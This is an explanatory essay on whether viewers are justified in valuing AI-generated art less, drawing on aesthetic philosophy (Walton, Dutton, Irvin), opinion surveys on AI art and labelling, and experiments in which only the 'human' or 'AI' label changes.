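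Irvin also defends some of what Koestler called snobbery. People improve their taste partly by spending time with work they don't yet understand, trusting that the artist understood something they have missed. Forgers abuse that trust, and undetected forgeries can distort a viewer's judgement of many works besides the ones they imitate.

The same reasoning gives viewers a fair reason to be less patient with AI pictures. If the pointless doorway that the digital artist Ilzo noticed were in a painting by a master, a viewer would do well to wonder what it was for. In an AI picture it is more likely to be an error, and an hour spent interpreting it may be an hour wasted. (If the person who wrote the prompt asked for the doorway, it deserves the hour after all.)

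### Seeing a picture as one kind of thing or another

Walton argued in *Categories of Art* (1970) that how a work strikes people depends on what kind of thing they take it to be. *Artworks or Aesthetic Objects?* (Savčić, 2025) explains Walton's terms. A feature is *standard* if a work needs it to belong to a category, as a painting needs to be flat. Viewers mostly ignore such features and respond to *variable* ones, such as colours and shapes, which differ between paintings. A *contra-standard* feature, such as an object sticking out of the canvas, tends to disqualify a work from being a painting.

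Walton imagines a society that has no paintings but makes "guernicas", reliefs that all have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but whose surfaces bulge and jut out in different ways. Picasso's painting would count there as a perfectly flat guernica. In the passage that Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression* (2020) reprints, Walton guesses that people who find the painting "violent, dynamic, vital, disturbing" would find it cold or dull if they had grown up in that society. They would barely notice the figures, which every guernica shares, and would be struck by its flatness.

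He did not conclude that every reaction is as good as any other. A work has the qualities that people perceive in it when they see it in the correct category, and Walton gave four considerations for deciding which category that is:

- The work has many of the features that are standard for the category.
- It comes off better when people see it that way.
- Its maker intended people to see it that way.
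- The maker's society already recognised the category.

Two of these concern the work's history, so on Walton's account studying a picture is not always enough to tell how good it is. Daniel Nathan objected that a work's visible features are usually enough to identify its category. Walton replied that any work fits countless absurd categories, such as music whose first, seventeenth and twenty-first harmonic intervals are major seconds, and that its features alone cannot rule these out. Nick Zangwill, who defends a moderate formalism, thinks categories merely help people to say how much of a quality a work has, just as calling a man "tall for a jockey" describes his height without changing it. On this view, the flat guernica and the painting would be equally lively, and people in the two societies would just be comparing them with different things.

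Savčić applies Walton's considerations to pictures from AICAN, a system that its developers trained on more than 80,000 works of Western art and designed to depart from known styles. AICAN has no intentions, and its new styles belong to no recognised category. Savčić concludes that its pictures have no correct category and should count as "aesthetic objects", like clouds or mountains, which people may see in opposing ways without anyone being wrong. If Savčić is right, Tom makes no mistake in finding the harbour lifeless, but critics of AI art can't say that Marta is mistaken in giving it a six.

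Savčić's argument covers only AICAN pictures that no human artist has modified. The researchers who imitated Sorolla had an intention, since they asked for an Impressionistic painting of fishing boats, and Impressionism is a well-established category. Walton also required that people be able to recognise a category by perception. Things that look like etchings are therefore a category in his sense, but etchings are not, because the word refers to a method of production. By the same rule, "looks like an AI picture" is a category and "made by AI" is not. Walton's theory can therefore explain why the glossy finish of so much AI art bores people who have seen thousands of examples and now treat it as standard, but it gives no obvious reason to rate an AI picture lower if it looks just like an oil painting.

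### Art as something a person did

Dutton's own theory of forgery gives critics of AI art more support. His example is Smith, who is thrilled by the speed and accuracy of a new recording of Liszt's piano studies. Smith then learns that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the tape. He loses his enthusiasm, and Dutton thinks he should, because Smith had enjoyed the speed as something he thought a pianist had achieved with ten fingers, not for its own sake.

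Dutton argues that every work of art is a performance, even a painting that has hung in a museum for centuries, because it shows how someone solved a problem. Fifteenth-century Italian painters had to paint the Madonna in a red robe and a blue cloak, colours that are awkward to harmonise. Ghirlandaio made the cloak smaller and greyer, while Filippino Lippi used it to cover the robe. A viewer who doesn't know the rule can still enjoy the colours but will miss what the painters did with them. On this theory, forgery is wrong because it misrepresents an achievement. Van Meegeren imitated seventeenth-century painting rather well in the twentieth century, which is respectable but isn't what Vermeer achieved.

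Dutton borrows an example from the philosopher John Dewey, about someone who enjoys an object they believe was carved and then learns that it is an accident of nature. They can still call it angular, fragile or even graceful, but not witty or economical, because we use those words to praise a maker. Tom could sort his words about the harbour in the same way. The light on the water is as lovely as before, but if he had called the brushwork confident, he should take that back, because nobody painted it.

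An AI picture with an honest label is not a forgery, and Dutton does not object to new technology as such. He would accept sped-up piano recordings if listeners knew about them and the engineers were credited, and he expects inventions to keep changing what counts as an achievement. His argument counts against Elias Marrow's museum card, which did not mention AI, but hardly counts against a print labelled "made with AI". Viewers of a labelled picture can ask what somebody achieved, and will sometimes conclude that it was not much. Commenting on a draft of Dutton's paper, Walton remarked that even a believer might not admire God for making the Grand Canyon, because it was too easy for an omnipotent being.

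Irvin objects that Dutton gives achievement too much weight. She imagines a painter who is losing her sight and works through a small magnifying glass, holding the rest of the canvas in memory. The painter's feat is remarkable, but a clash in style between two parts of the painting is still a flaw. Viewers may blame her less for it without thinking the picture any better. Sumner claimed that writing a more accurate book on evolution than Darwin's would not make someone a better scientist than Darwin, which led to a similar argument among readers. One commenter agreed that people praise innovation but insisted that a painting nobody can distinguish from a Rembrandt is just as good.

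Dutton could answer that admiring a work and admiring its maker are less separate in art, because people often look at a work to see what its maker could do. But his argument supports only part of what critics say. Dutton distinguishes enjoying a thing from admiring it, which involves esteem. When Tom learns that the harbour picture was made from one typed line, he has good reason to admire it less, but no reason to stop enjoying the light on the water.

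### How people value originals and effort

Psychologists have studied whether ordinary people think about art in this way. Newman and Bloom (2012), in *Art and authenticity*, ran five experiments to find out why people value an original more than an identical duplicate. Participants read about an original object and its duplicate, and the researchers varied the type of object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture, and the circumstances in which each was made. One explanation was that people see art as a creative performance, a view for which Newman cites Dutton, as the artists' organisation a-n notes. The other was contagion, the feeling that an object takes on something of the artist through physical contact. According to the British Psychological Society's account, both play a part, and even a perfect copy falls short on each.

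An AI picture would do badly by both standards, but contagion would also count against a digital illustration that a person drew on a tablet and never touched on paper. *The Mind in the Object* describes studies that separately varied whether an object was handmade or machine-made and whether its symbolic content came from a person or from software. The studies found a preference for human expression that neither touch nor creative performance could explain. The preference appeared only for objects that carry a meaning, not for useful or decorative ones. This would fit Marta, who is stricter about prizes than about phone wallpaper.

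People also care how much effort went into a work. In 2004 Justin Kruger and colleagues reported three experiments, on a poem, paintings, and medieval arms and armour. As Big Think recounts, they told half the readers of the poem that it had taken four hours to write and the other half that it had taken 18. The 18-hour group rated the poem more highly and put a higher price on it. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Do we overvalue the difficult?* (2003), notes that such effects are strongest where quality is hard to judge by other means.

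The preference for effort is not very stable. In two experiments, Cho and Schwarz (2008, *Of great art and untalented artists*) reminded some people that good art takes effort and others that it takes talent, or changed whether people judged quality or talent first. People drew different conclusions from the artist's effort depending on which idea they had in mind.

These experiments describe how people value art, but they cannot settle how people should value it. Similarly, a survey might show that most people believe a coin is due for tails after five heads, but that would not be evidence about how coins behave. In Pacific Standard's *Why Original Artworks Move Us More Than Reproductions*, Newman stresses that his results concern what people think makes originals valuable, not what actually does.

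A strange psychological cause also doesn't prove that a preference is foolish. *The Vanity of Small Differences* argues that contagion effects are not clearly irrational in judgements of art, even if they originate in magical thinking. Someone who refuses to swap her grandmother's ring for an identical copy may just care which ring her grandmother wore, without believing that any of her grandmother is in the gold.

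Disliking a work because it took little effort can be a mistake if effort is being used as a sign of quality. Readers who assume a poem is good because it took 18 hours to write are guessing at its quality, and they can check by reading it. For pictures, this used to be a sensible guess because fine detail usually took a long time. Generators can now produce that detail quickly, so people can no longer infer that a picture is bad because it took ten seconds to make. Someone who simply admires hard work isn't guessing about quality and doesn't make this mistake.

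### The prompter and the photographer

Defenders of AI art can accept most of this and reply that a person did make the picture, using a new tool. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* (Dolese, 2026) describes expert prompting as a learned skill in which the prompter refines an idea by responding to what the model produces. Dolese thinks audiences overlook this work because they cannot reconstruct how it led to the picture, so they see the prompter as a curator who merely chose it.

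An artist can be the author of a work without making every mark in it. Sherrie Levine photographed Walker Evans's photographs and exhibited the results as her own art. In *Appropriation and Authorship in Contemporary Art*, Irvin (2005) argues that such artists are authors because they bear ultimate responsibility for the aims they pursue, while forgers are not, because the task of forgery sets their main aims. By that standard, a prompter with an idea of her own is an author, and someone who uses the software to produce more of whatever has sold recently has a weaker claim. But an author doesn't deserve credit for everything in a picture. If the prompter typed "harbour at dusk" and the model added reflections, she deserves little of the credit for them.

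People made similar complaints about photography. Charles Baudelaire, reviewing the Paris Salon of 1859, called it "art's most mortal enemy", and many of his contemporaries saw the camera as a machine that copied whatever was in front of it. In 1884 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a photograph of Oscar Wilde could have an author. It ruled that the photographer was the author because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and arranged the light. Few people now deny that photographs can be art, and defenders of AI art expect opinion to shift in the same way.

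People who compare AI art to early photography may be right about where opinion is heading, but the eventual acceptance of photography does not show that people are wrong to resist AI art. A photographer has to find or arrange something in the world, whereas a prompter can leave nearly everything to the model. Image models also need millions of other people's pictures before they can work, which cameras did not.

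People also came to accept photography, but they still care how a picture was made. Suppose a gallery shows what looks like a lifelike oil painting of a wet street, and visitors then learn that it is a photograph printed on canvas. Even those who love photography will be less impressed, because capturing every reflection in a puddle is much harder with paint than with a camera. People learned to judge photographs by what photographers do, such as choosing the moment and the viewpoint. If AI art follows the same path, viewers will come to admire good prompters for what prompters do, and they will still want to know which pictures are AI-made.

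### Whether the contempt is about status

Alexander suspects that concern for status, a less respectable motive, also plays a part. He wrote that it seems "very human to venerate sophisticated prestigious people" and to look down on whatever feels new, low-status or too easy for ordinary people to get. Neither impulse need have anything to do with the painting. Koestler also blamed snobbery, but Alexander better explains why snobs would object to AI art in particular, because owning or liking a handsome picture no longer sets anyone apart if everyone can have one in ten seconds.

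The art market gives him some support. Chicago Booth's *Why We'll Invest in a Banksy* describes a day when a street vendor in New York sold original canvases by the graffiti artist Banksy without saying whose they were. The vendor waited four hours for a first sale, of two canvases at $30 each. Each was worth at least $150,000 on the art market. The passers-by could see everything about the canvases except the name, so the name must account for nearly all of the difference in price. (Price is a poor measure of artistic merit, though, since collectors also pay for rarity and for the chance to resell.)

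The game designer Frank Lantz, in *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, concedes that Alexander has a point, and adds that artists like Duchamp, Warhol and Koons spent their careers on it. But he thinks art is people's ongoing project, in which each work responds to earlier ones, and that a picture cut off from this context has lost part of its meaning. He also denies that disdain for corny work is only a status game. He quotes an AI poem that readers in one study had rated highly, in which the rustling of the trees leads to "the buzzing of the bees", and says that a writer as good as Alexander must be able to see how bad it is. The poem is corny, but this is a poor argument against AI because the poem would be no better if a person had written it.

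Status could explain why some people sneer at AI pictures, but it doesn't easily explain why the same people treasure pictures that have no prestige. Parents put their children's drawings on the fridge, and families keep a grandfather's clumsy watercolours for decades. They keep these pictures because of who made them, even though many are worse than what a generator makes in seconds.

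## Opinion surveys on AI art and on labels

Polls give a rough idea of how many people say they care who made a picture, but they cannot settle whether people are right to care.

### How Americans expect to react

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked Americans about a case close to Marta's: how they would react if they saw a painting they really liked and later found out that AI had made it. *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, published that September, reports that 49% said they would like the painting less and 48% said their views would not change. For a song, 38% said they would like it less and 58% said their views would not change. The centre, which gets most of its money from the Pew Charitable Trusts, surveyed 5,023 adults from a panel it recruits by drawing home addresses at random.

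Half the sample answered about the painting and the other half about the song, each with a margin of error of just over two percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2025). The split on the painting is therefore a statistical tie, but the 11-point gap between the painting and the song is too large to attribute to chance. Only 3% in each half said they would like the work more.

The answer "like the painting less" covers both small and large drops in liking. Marta, whose rating would drop from six to five, would have to choose it, and so would someone who would throw the picture out. The 49% is therefore not the share of Americans who would reject the painting.

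The researchers describe people who said their views would not change as expressing no opinion in either direction. But a person who expects to like a painting just as much after learning that AI made it has taken a fairly clear position, close to informed acceptance. Her answer is still a prediction about an imaginary painting, and people often mispredict their own feelings. Some respondents may also have read the option differently, since someone who already disapproves of AI art and expects to keep disapproving could truthfully choose it.

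Answers leaned negative in all seven situations the pollsters described. If a candidate had used AI to write a speech they liked, 71% of respondents would think less of the candidate. An AI decision on a loan would put off 57%, and 56% would have less confidence in a news article they had learned from. Negative answers made up 45% for a doctor's treatment and 41% for a customer service chat. The song drew the fewest negative answers, so Americans do not seem to hold art to an especially high standard. They minded AI more where they had relied on somebody's word or had money at stake.

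Young adults minded most, with 66% of those under 30 saying they would like the painting less, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. For the song, the figures were 53% and 26%. This pattern is a problem for the prediction that AI art will win acceptance as photography did. If opinion shifts because a generation grows up with the new tool, the youngest adults should mind least. Their views may still soften, however, and a single survey cannot show a trend. White adults were also more negative about the painting (54%) than Asian (49%), Hispanic (40%) and Black adults (34%).

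### Preferring human work in general

The European Commission's *Europeans’ attitudes towards culture* (2025) asked about AI art as a category. The Commission paid for 26,319 interviews in the 27 EU countries in February and March 2025, most of them face to face. Interviewers read out the statement "You generally prefer human-made content to AI-generated content", and 77% agreed. (That is the figure in the detailed table. The summary at the front gives 81%.)

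A person can prefer human work and still be happy with an AI picture, so this result doesn't establish that Europeans are much more hostile to AI art than Americans. People also tend to agree with statements that an interviewer reads to them, and this statement was worded in only one direction. The age gap is also missing, with 78% of Europeans aged 15 to 24 agreeing and 74% of those aged 55 and over.

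The same interviews contain better evidence about why people prefer human work. Among people who said they could not tell AI works from human ones, 69% still preferred human-made content. Failing a blind test would hardly contradict them, since they had already said they could not tell the difference. They must either care about something other than a difference they can see or hear, or assume that AI work is worse without having noticed that it is.

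Worry about artists' income is also partly separate from taste. Overall, 73% were concerned about what generative AI might do to artists' jobs or earnings, as were 55% of the minority who did not prefer human-made content.

In Russia, the music service KION Music and the technology site Hi-Tech Mail ran a survey, which the trade publication Sostav covered in *59% опрошенных россиян выступают против использования ИИ в искусстве* (2026) ("59% of Russians surveyed oppose the use of AI in art"). Sostav gives no sample size or method, so the numbers are only a rough guide. Of those surveyed, 59% thought people in creative professions should not use AI in their work, and 60% thought its use lowers society's cultural level. A third would allow AI in architecture and nearly as many in film, but only 18% in visual art, 11% in literature and 10% in theatre.

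However, 63% of these Russians said they would not pay extra for work made only by people. This could mean that their opposition is weak, but it could also reflect a view that human work is the normal product and that nobody should have to pay a premium for it.

Alessandra Micalizzi's 2026 Italian study, *Ethics in Creative Production with a Focus on the (Italian) Public’s Perceptions*, combined interviews, an online survey of a representative sample, and a task in which participants judged images and sounds, some made by people and some by AI. Participants often found the AI works technically proficient and aesthetically convincing, but rarely considered them fully creative or thought they had a real author. Reporting only one of these findings could suggest either that Italians like AI art or that they don't.

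### What the wording changes

Pollsters can get quite different answers by changing what they ask people to picture. Meltwater, which sells media monitoring to public relations departments, published *Trust in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) using survey data from the polling company YouGov. The survey covered almost 10,000 adults in seven countries. It found that 53% considered generative AI acceptable in entertainment content, but only 38% were comfortable with AI creating images and only 30% with AI creating audio. Many people find things acceptable, in the sense that they should be allowed, without being comfortable with them. "Entertainment content" is also vague enough that respondents could picture a film with some computer effects.

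People's answers depend heavily on whether the question presents AI as an artist's tool or as the artist's replacement. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* describes a 2026 survey with Bentley University in which 75% accepted AI for brainstorming and early drafts of advertisements, provided the business disclosed it. Acceptance fell to 53% for the final text, images or video, and 62% rejected AI-made people or voices even with disclosure. Advertising is not quite art, but people show some of the same resistance to AI in music. Angus Reid Forum USA surveyed 1,007 American adults and found that 55% would rather artists did not use AI in their creative work at all.

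The Russian question belongs with that last one. It was about artists who *use* AI, which includes both a painter who tries out colour schemes with it and someone who types a prompt and keeps the result. Some of the 59% who said no might have meant to include the painter. Others were probably thinking only of the person typing a prompt, and asking about the two separately would produce different numbers.

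Survey questions also differ in whether they concern quality or ethics. Among the YouGov respondents, who chose from a list of concerns about generative AI in content creation, 43% worried about a possible lack of creativity, originality or human perspective, but 58% worried that AI might copy people's work without proper credit and 57% that writers and artists might lose their jobs to it. Headlines saying that people "oppose AI art" usually omit which of these concerns they have.

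### Music listeners and the three-track test

The French streaming company Deezer paid the pollster Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults in eight countries in October 2025. People first heard three tracks and said whether each was fully AI-generated. Deezer (2025) announced that 97% of participants failed, and many news outlets cited this as proof that almost nobody can tell AI music from human music.

Only 3% of participants passed Deezer's test, which used two AI-made tracks and one human-made track. Deezer does not define failure, but presumably a person had to get all three right to pass. Someone who flipped a coin for each track would do that 12.5% of the time, and people who simply heard no difference should have done about as well. The most likely explanation for the lower score is that these particular tracks misled listeners, though a "don't know" option, if there was one, would also have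 lowered it. The human track came from a 1970 album by the British rock band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). The test shows that these three tracks can fool nearly everybody, but it does not measure how often listeners go wrong in general.

How confident people feel also depends on the question. In the YouGov survey, 62% of Americans agreed with the statement "I think I can spot AI-generated content". When the Pew Research Center asked Americans how confident they were of telling whether AI or people had made pictures, video and text, only 12% were very or extremely confident, and another 35% were somewhat confident. In the Russian survey, 28% claimed they always recognise AI music.

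According to Sostav, 77% of the Russian respondents said they had no AI tracks in their playlists, but 72% said they could recognise such tracks only some of the time or not at all. Many of the 77% therefore cannot know whether their playlists are free of AI tracks.

In Deezer's 2025 survey, 66% of people who use streaming services said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, and 40% said they would skip it without listening if they came across it. Those figures add up to 106%, so at least 6% gave both answers, which seem to conflict. They may have meant that they would try it once on purpose and then avoid it, or they may just have agreed with two statements that each sounded reasonable. The survey also found, less ambiguously, that only 11% thought the charts should treat AI music equally.

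### Why people want labels

The polls mostly agree on labels. In *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support*, the survey company Verasight asked about labels in general terms, and only 6% of Americans opposed requiring them. Angelo gives the figure for brands from the survey by YouGov and Meltwater in *Consumers demand AI transparency from brands, global study finds*.

| Source | People asked | What should carry a label | In favour |
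|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | 9,000 adults in eight countries, October 2025 | Fully AI-generated music | 80% |
| Verasight | 1,509 US adults, July–August 2025 | Content that AI generated or heavily modified | 71% |
| Angelo | 9,869 adults in seven countries, February–March 2026 | Brands' content made with generative AI | 86% |
| Sostav | Russians, number not given, November 2026 | Works made with AI | 93% |

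These percentages need some discounting, because respondents give up nothing by supporting a label and few people will tell a pollster that they want less information. In January 2015, Oklahoma State University's regular food survey found that about 80% of Americans supported mandatory labels on food containing DNA, even though nearly all food contains it. Deezer also has an interest in the result, since it advertised itself as the only streaming platform that tagged AI music.

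Even after that discount, the demand for labels is evidence that people expect to draw a wrong conclusion when a label is missing. If they thought a missing label told them nothing, and did not care either way, they would have little reason to ask for one. Deezer's figures suggest that the wrong conclusion is that a person made the work. Among streaming users, 58% believed that their service had never recommended fully AI-generated music to them, and 25% were unsure. Hardly any services labelled such music at the time, so most of the 58% had probably heard unlabelled songs and assumed that people made them. Viewers of unlabelled pictures may make the same assumption.

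Not disclosing how a work was made does not always mislead people. Readers know that politicians and footballers use ghostwriters, and *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, notes that the law has never required publishers to disclose them. The article treats AI as a different case. It also points out that producers have a reason not to disclose AI use, because only human-authored work can have copyright in the United States, and they could lose the right to profit from the work.

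People who want AI art labeled don't necessarily want to avoid it. In the survey for Deezer, 80% of adults wanted clear labels on AI music, but only 45% of streaming users wanted to filter it out. Many people apparently want to know when music is AI-generated but would still listen to it, which is evidence of informed acceptance.

### Whether people would label their own work

In July 2026 the company Use.AI published a survey of 7,200 adults in the United States, Britain, the rest of Europe and Latin America. It found that 46% would publish work created mainly by AI without saying so, and 54% thought that other people should disclose their use of AI. TechRadar's *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI* describes the 46% as half, and reports that these same adults believe others should disclose. Use.AI sells access to AI models, so it gains if people come to see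 undisclosed use as normal, and The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* points out that the company did not disclose its sampling method.

The published totals do not establish the contradiction that both outlets report. Since 46% and 54% add up to exactly 100%, the people who would stay silent and the people who want disclosure could be entirely different people. Some of the 7,200 respondents surely gave both answers, but Use.AI would have to publish that figure to show how many.

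The survey also covered work in general, including emails and reports, and few people think an email needs an author in the way a painting does. More relevantly, 69% considered AI-generated work their own if they had written the instructions and approved the final version. People who believe this may see no need to disclose that they used AI, but they could still feel cheated on learning that a stranger's picture came from a prompt.

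### What LaPiere's hotel keepers knew

People who distrust polls on AI art often say that behaviour is a better guide than talk. The classic evidence for this is Richard LaPiere's *Attitudes vs. Actions* (1934). In the early 1930s, when hostility towards Chinese people was widespread in the United States, LaPiere drove about 10,000 miles around the country with a young Chinese couple. The three asked for service at 251 hotels, tourist camps, restaurants and cafés, and all but one tourist camp served them.

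Six months after the visits, LaPiere wrote to the owners and asked whether they would "accept members of the Chinese race as guests". He got 128 replies. Of the restaurants and cafés that answered, 92% said no, as did 91% of the hotels and other lodgings. Only one owner gave a plain yes, and the rest said it would depend. All but one of the places he had visited had served Chinese guests. Yet even if every owner who ignored the letter would have said yes, nearly half of those places would still have said no.

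The gap between opinion polls and blind ratings of AI art differs from the gap LaPiere found between hotels' letters and their conduct. The clerks could see that the couple were Chinese, which was the fact that was supposed to matter to them, and they gave them a room anyway. A person who rates an unlabelled picture does not know whether AI made it. A blind rating is more like a room booked by post under the name of Smith, and a confirmed booking of that kind would not have shown that the owner accepted Chinese guests.

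His results also need careful interpretation, because the person who answered the letter was not necessarily the person who had been at the desk. The letter asked about a whole category of people, whom the owner could imagine as badly as he liked, while the clerk met two pleasant, well-dressed travellers who spoke good English and had a white professor with them. Writing "no" on a form is also much easier than saying it to someone's face. Some of the clerks may have disliked serving the couple but done it to avoid a scene.

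LaPiere's findings give good reason to doubt that all of the 59% of Russians who oppose artists' use of AI would avoid art made with it. The closest equivalent to his hotel visits would be to follow people who say they object to AI art and count how often they play, buy or hang up works they know to be AI-made.

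## Experiments that change only the label

The Pew Research Center asked people to imagine liking a painting and then learning that AI had made it. Psychologists can instead show people an actual picture, tell them who made it, and ask them to rate it.

Suppose a researcher shows Marta's harbour picture to 200 people. A computer picks 100 of them at random to see it with the caption "made by a human artist", and the rest see "made by AI". Because the assignment is random, the two groups should differ very little in taste, age or mood. If the first group rates the picture 5.6 out of seven on average and the second rates it 5.2, the label effect is 0.4 points, and the captions are the only likely cause.

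The picture has only one maker, so one of the captions must be false. If AI made it, the people who read "made by AI" know what they are rating, so their scores measure the liking part of informed acceptance. Most reports of these experiments focus on the gap between the two groups, but how highly the "made by AI" group rates the picture also matters.

### The average of the experiments

*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025) is a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many experiments, to estimate how large the label effect usually is. *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the meta-analysis used 191 measurements from experiments published between January 2017 and September 2024. Each experiment compared art with an AI label to art with a human label or no label.

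De Rooij sorted the measurements by what people were judging:

| What people judged | Studies | Measurements | Average effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic visual qualities, such as colour and shape | 6 | 16 | Small, negative |
| Meaning, including skill, creativity and profundity | 26 | 49 | Moderate, negative |
| Feelings and value, including beauty, awe and liking | 27 | 94 | Small, negative |

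Researchers often express such effects as Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. With a *d* of 0.2, a random person who saw the human label would give a higher score than a random person who saw the AI label about 56% of the time. With a *d* of 0.5, this rises to about 64%.

The AI label therefore lowers people's opinion of what went into a picture more than it lowers their enjoyment of it. This is reasonable under Dutton's distinction between admiring a work and enjoying it. It is harder to explain why the label should make the picture look less colourful, and only six studies address this.

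The experiments' results also vary by more than chance can explain, even after de Rooij allowed for several differences between the experiments. The bias was stronger online than in laboratories and galleries. It affected judgements of meaning less for pictures of recognisable things than for abstract ones, but affected emotional response more. De Rooij concludes that the bias is unlikely to be a fixed feature of how people see art, and told Dolan that it nearly disappears in some settings.

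### How far the scores fall

*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments. In the first, run in 2017, long before Midjourney, 119 people rated 28 pictures. Half were lesser-known works by artists such as Andy Warhol and Paul Gauguin, and half were AI pictures in the same artists' styles. Each person saw 14 pictures labeled as human-made and 14 labeled as AI-made. The labels were assigned at random, so some were true.

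The AI-labelled pictures scored 0.18 points lower on a seven-point scale, averaged over eight questions. More than 70% of participants said they could not have told the two kinds apart without the labels.

Horton and colleagues report this result as a *d* of 0.51, which sounds much bigger than 0.18 points because they divided the gap by how much the label effect varied from person to person, about 0.36 points, and not by the spread of the scores themselves. The shift was fairly consistent across participants, but it was still small. If the individual effects follow a bell curve, about 69% of the participants gave higher scores to the pictures with human labels, and the other 31% leaned the other way, some of them by chance.

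In the same year, Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues published *Humans versus AI*, which used 30 pictures, all from the AI art website Artbreeder. Each of the 149 participants saw roughly half of them falsely labelled as human-made. The AI label lowered liking by a *d* of 0.17, beauty by 0.22, profundity by 0.47 and estimated worth by 0.61. Horton used a different formula for *d*, by which the effect on liking would be about 0.22. That is close to the 0.25 in Horton's first experiment, which used different pictures.

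Both teams found that the label had its biggest effect on judgments of monetary value. In Horton's last experiment, in 2023, the AI label cut people's estimates of a painting's value by 62%. But such estimates partly reflect what people think about the market. Someone who loves the harbour picture can still reasonably guess that an AI-made version would sell for less, because anyone can produce another one cheaply. The drop in liking is better evidence about the viewer's own taste.

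The label effect has persisted as generators have improved. Wang and colleagues made 200 paintings in 2026 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image and kept 94 that people could not reliably identify as AI-made. In their first experiment, paintings averaged 5.29 out of seven with a human label and 4.87 with an AI label.

The gap was wider in an experiment by Cunningham, Radvansky and Brockmole (2025), in *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence*. They showed 24 biblical scenes by DALL-E 2 to 92 students at the University of Notre Dame, most of them Roman Catholic. They falsely told half the participants that students on a course called "Picturing the Bible" had made the pictures. That group rated the pictures 5.12 out of seven on average, compared with 4.47 in the group that knew about the AI. The paper reports a *d* of 0.22, but the averages and spreads it gives imply about 0.73. The researchers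 chose religious art to make the contrast between people and machines as sharp as possible, so the gap is probably larger than it would be for most pictures.

In both of these experiments, the AI label was true, and the average score under it was still above four, the midpoint of the scale. In another of Horton's experiments, 87% of the people who saw only AI labels still counted the vast majority of the pictures as art. Most people in these studies like a picture somewhat less when they learn that AI made it, but they do not recoil from it.

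### One picture at a time, or two

The size of the label effect depends a lot on whether people can compare pictures with different labels. Horton's second experiment used the same 28 pictures, but each of the 415 participants saw only one kind of caption, or none. AI-labelled pictures still scored lower for skill and expense than unlabelled ones. Differences in ratings such as colourfulness and complexity, clear in the first experiment, were no longer statistically significant.

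This gives some reason to doubt that the AI label makes pictures look duller. A person who sees "human" and "AI" labels alternating can guess what the study is about, and may mark the AI pictures down on every question, including the ones about colour. A person who sees only one kind of label doesn't have that clue.

*Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether studies of human and AI art contradict each other because they ask people in different ways. In the study, 250 people rated art on a scale and 102 chose between two works. Those who chose tended to prefer human art, but the ratings did not reliably show this preference.

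The researchers think that rating scales are not sensitive enough. That may be right, but a forced choice is bad at measuring how strong a preference is, so it can make a weak one look strong. If everybody liked the human picture better by a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, almost nobody would rate it higher, but everybody would pick it in a forced choice.

Jacobs and colleagues argue that choosing is closer to how people encounter art in real life. This is true of somebody buying a print, who can compare a dozen and will choose based on a small preference, but less true of somebody scrolling through a feed, who sees one picture at a time and doesn't need to pick a favorite.

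### Poems, stories and literary style

The largest set of label experiments is about writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports sixteen experiments run between March 2023 and June 2024. They had 27,491 participants in total, according to Dolan's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (2026). In most of them, people read a poem or story by ChatGPT and rated it after being told, truthfully or not, who had written it. According to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, the AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, which would reduce a score of 5.0 to about 4.7.

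Readers preferred writing credited to a person over writing credited to ChatGPT, even though the person was usually identified only as "a participant in a prior study", so they were not responding to a famous name.

The researchers spent much of the project trying to eliminate the penalty. The paper's *Online Appendix* describes experiments with stories in the first and third person, and with stories about people, animals, aliens and robots. Some readers first read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities, and others were told to judge coherence instead of artistry. None of these changes reliably reduced the penalty. Two effects appeared once and did not replicate, which suggests they were flukes. The penalty was smaller for stories about aliens in one experiment but not in the next, and giving the AI a name and a face made the penalty worse in one experiment but not in two follow-ups.

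In a test with five prize-winning stories written by people, the label "a person using AI" lowered a story's appeal by 0.390 points, almost as much as the label "AI" did (0.393).

Many of the experiments on pictures describe AI as an independent artist. De Rooij told Dolan that people might be less hostile if researchers described it as artists actually use it, as a responsive material. In Horton's last experiment, the caption for a collaborative painting said that the artist had worked with a program "capable of imagining and painting entirely of its own accord", which would alarm many people who have no objection to software. Even so, the painting's ratings fell between those of human and AI work, so people did give the artist some credit. Readers in the story experiments gave the human writer no credit for a collaboration with AI, which counts against de Rooij's suggestion.

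In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) tested judgments of literary style using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a French book from 1947 that tells the same anecdote about a man on a bus in 99 ways. They picked 30 of Queneau's versions in English translation and had GPT-4 write competing versions, such as a sonnet and a telling in Cockney. Then 556 people compared five pairs each and chose the passage that better matched the style. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

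| Labels on the two passages | People who chose the AI passage | AI models' choices of the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points, or about one choice in seven. That was enough to turn a slight preference for GPT-4 into a slight preference for Queneau, but most of the choices probably did not depend on the labels. The AI models' choices moved by 34.3 points, a far stronger bias against AI writing than people showed. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned this bias from people during training.

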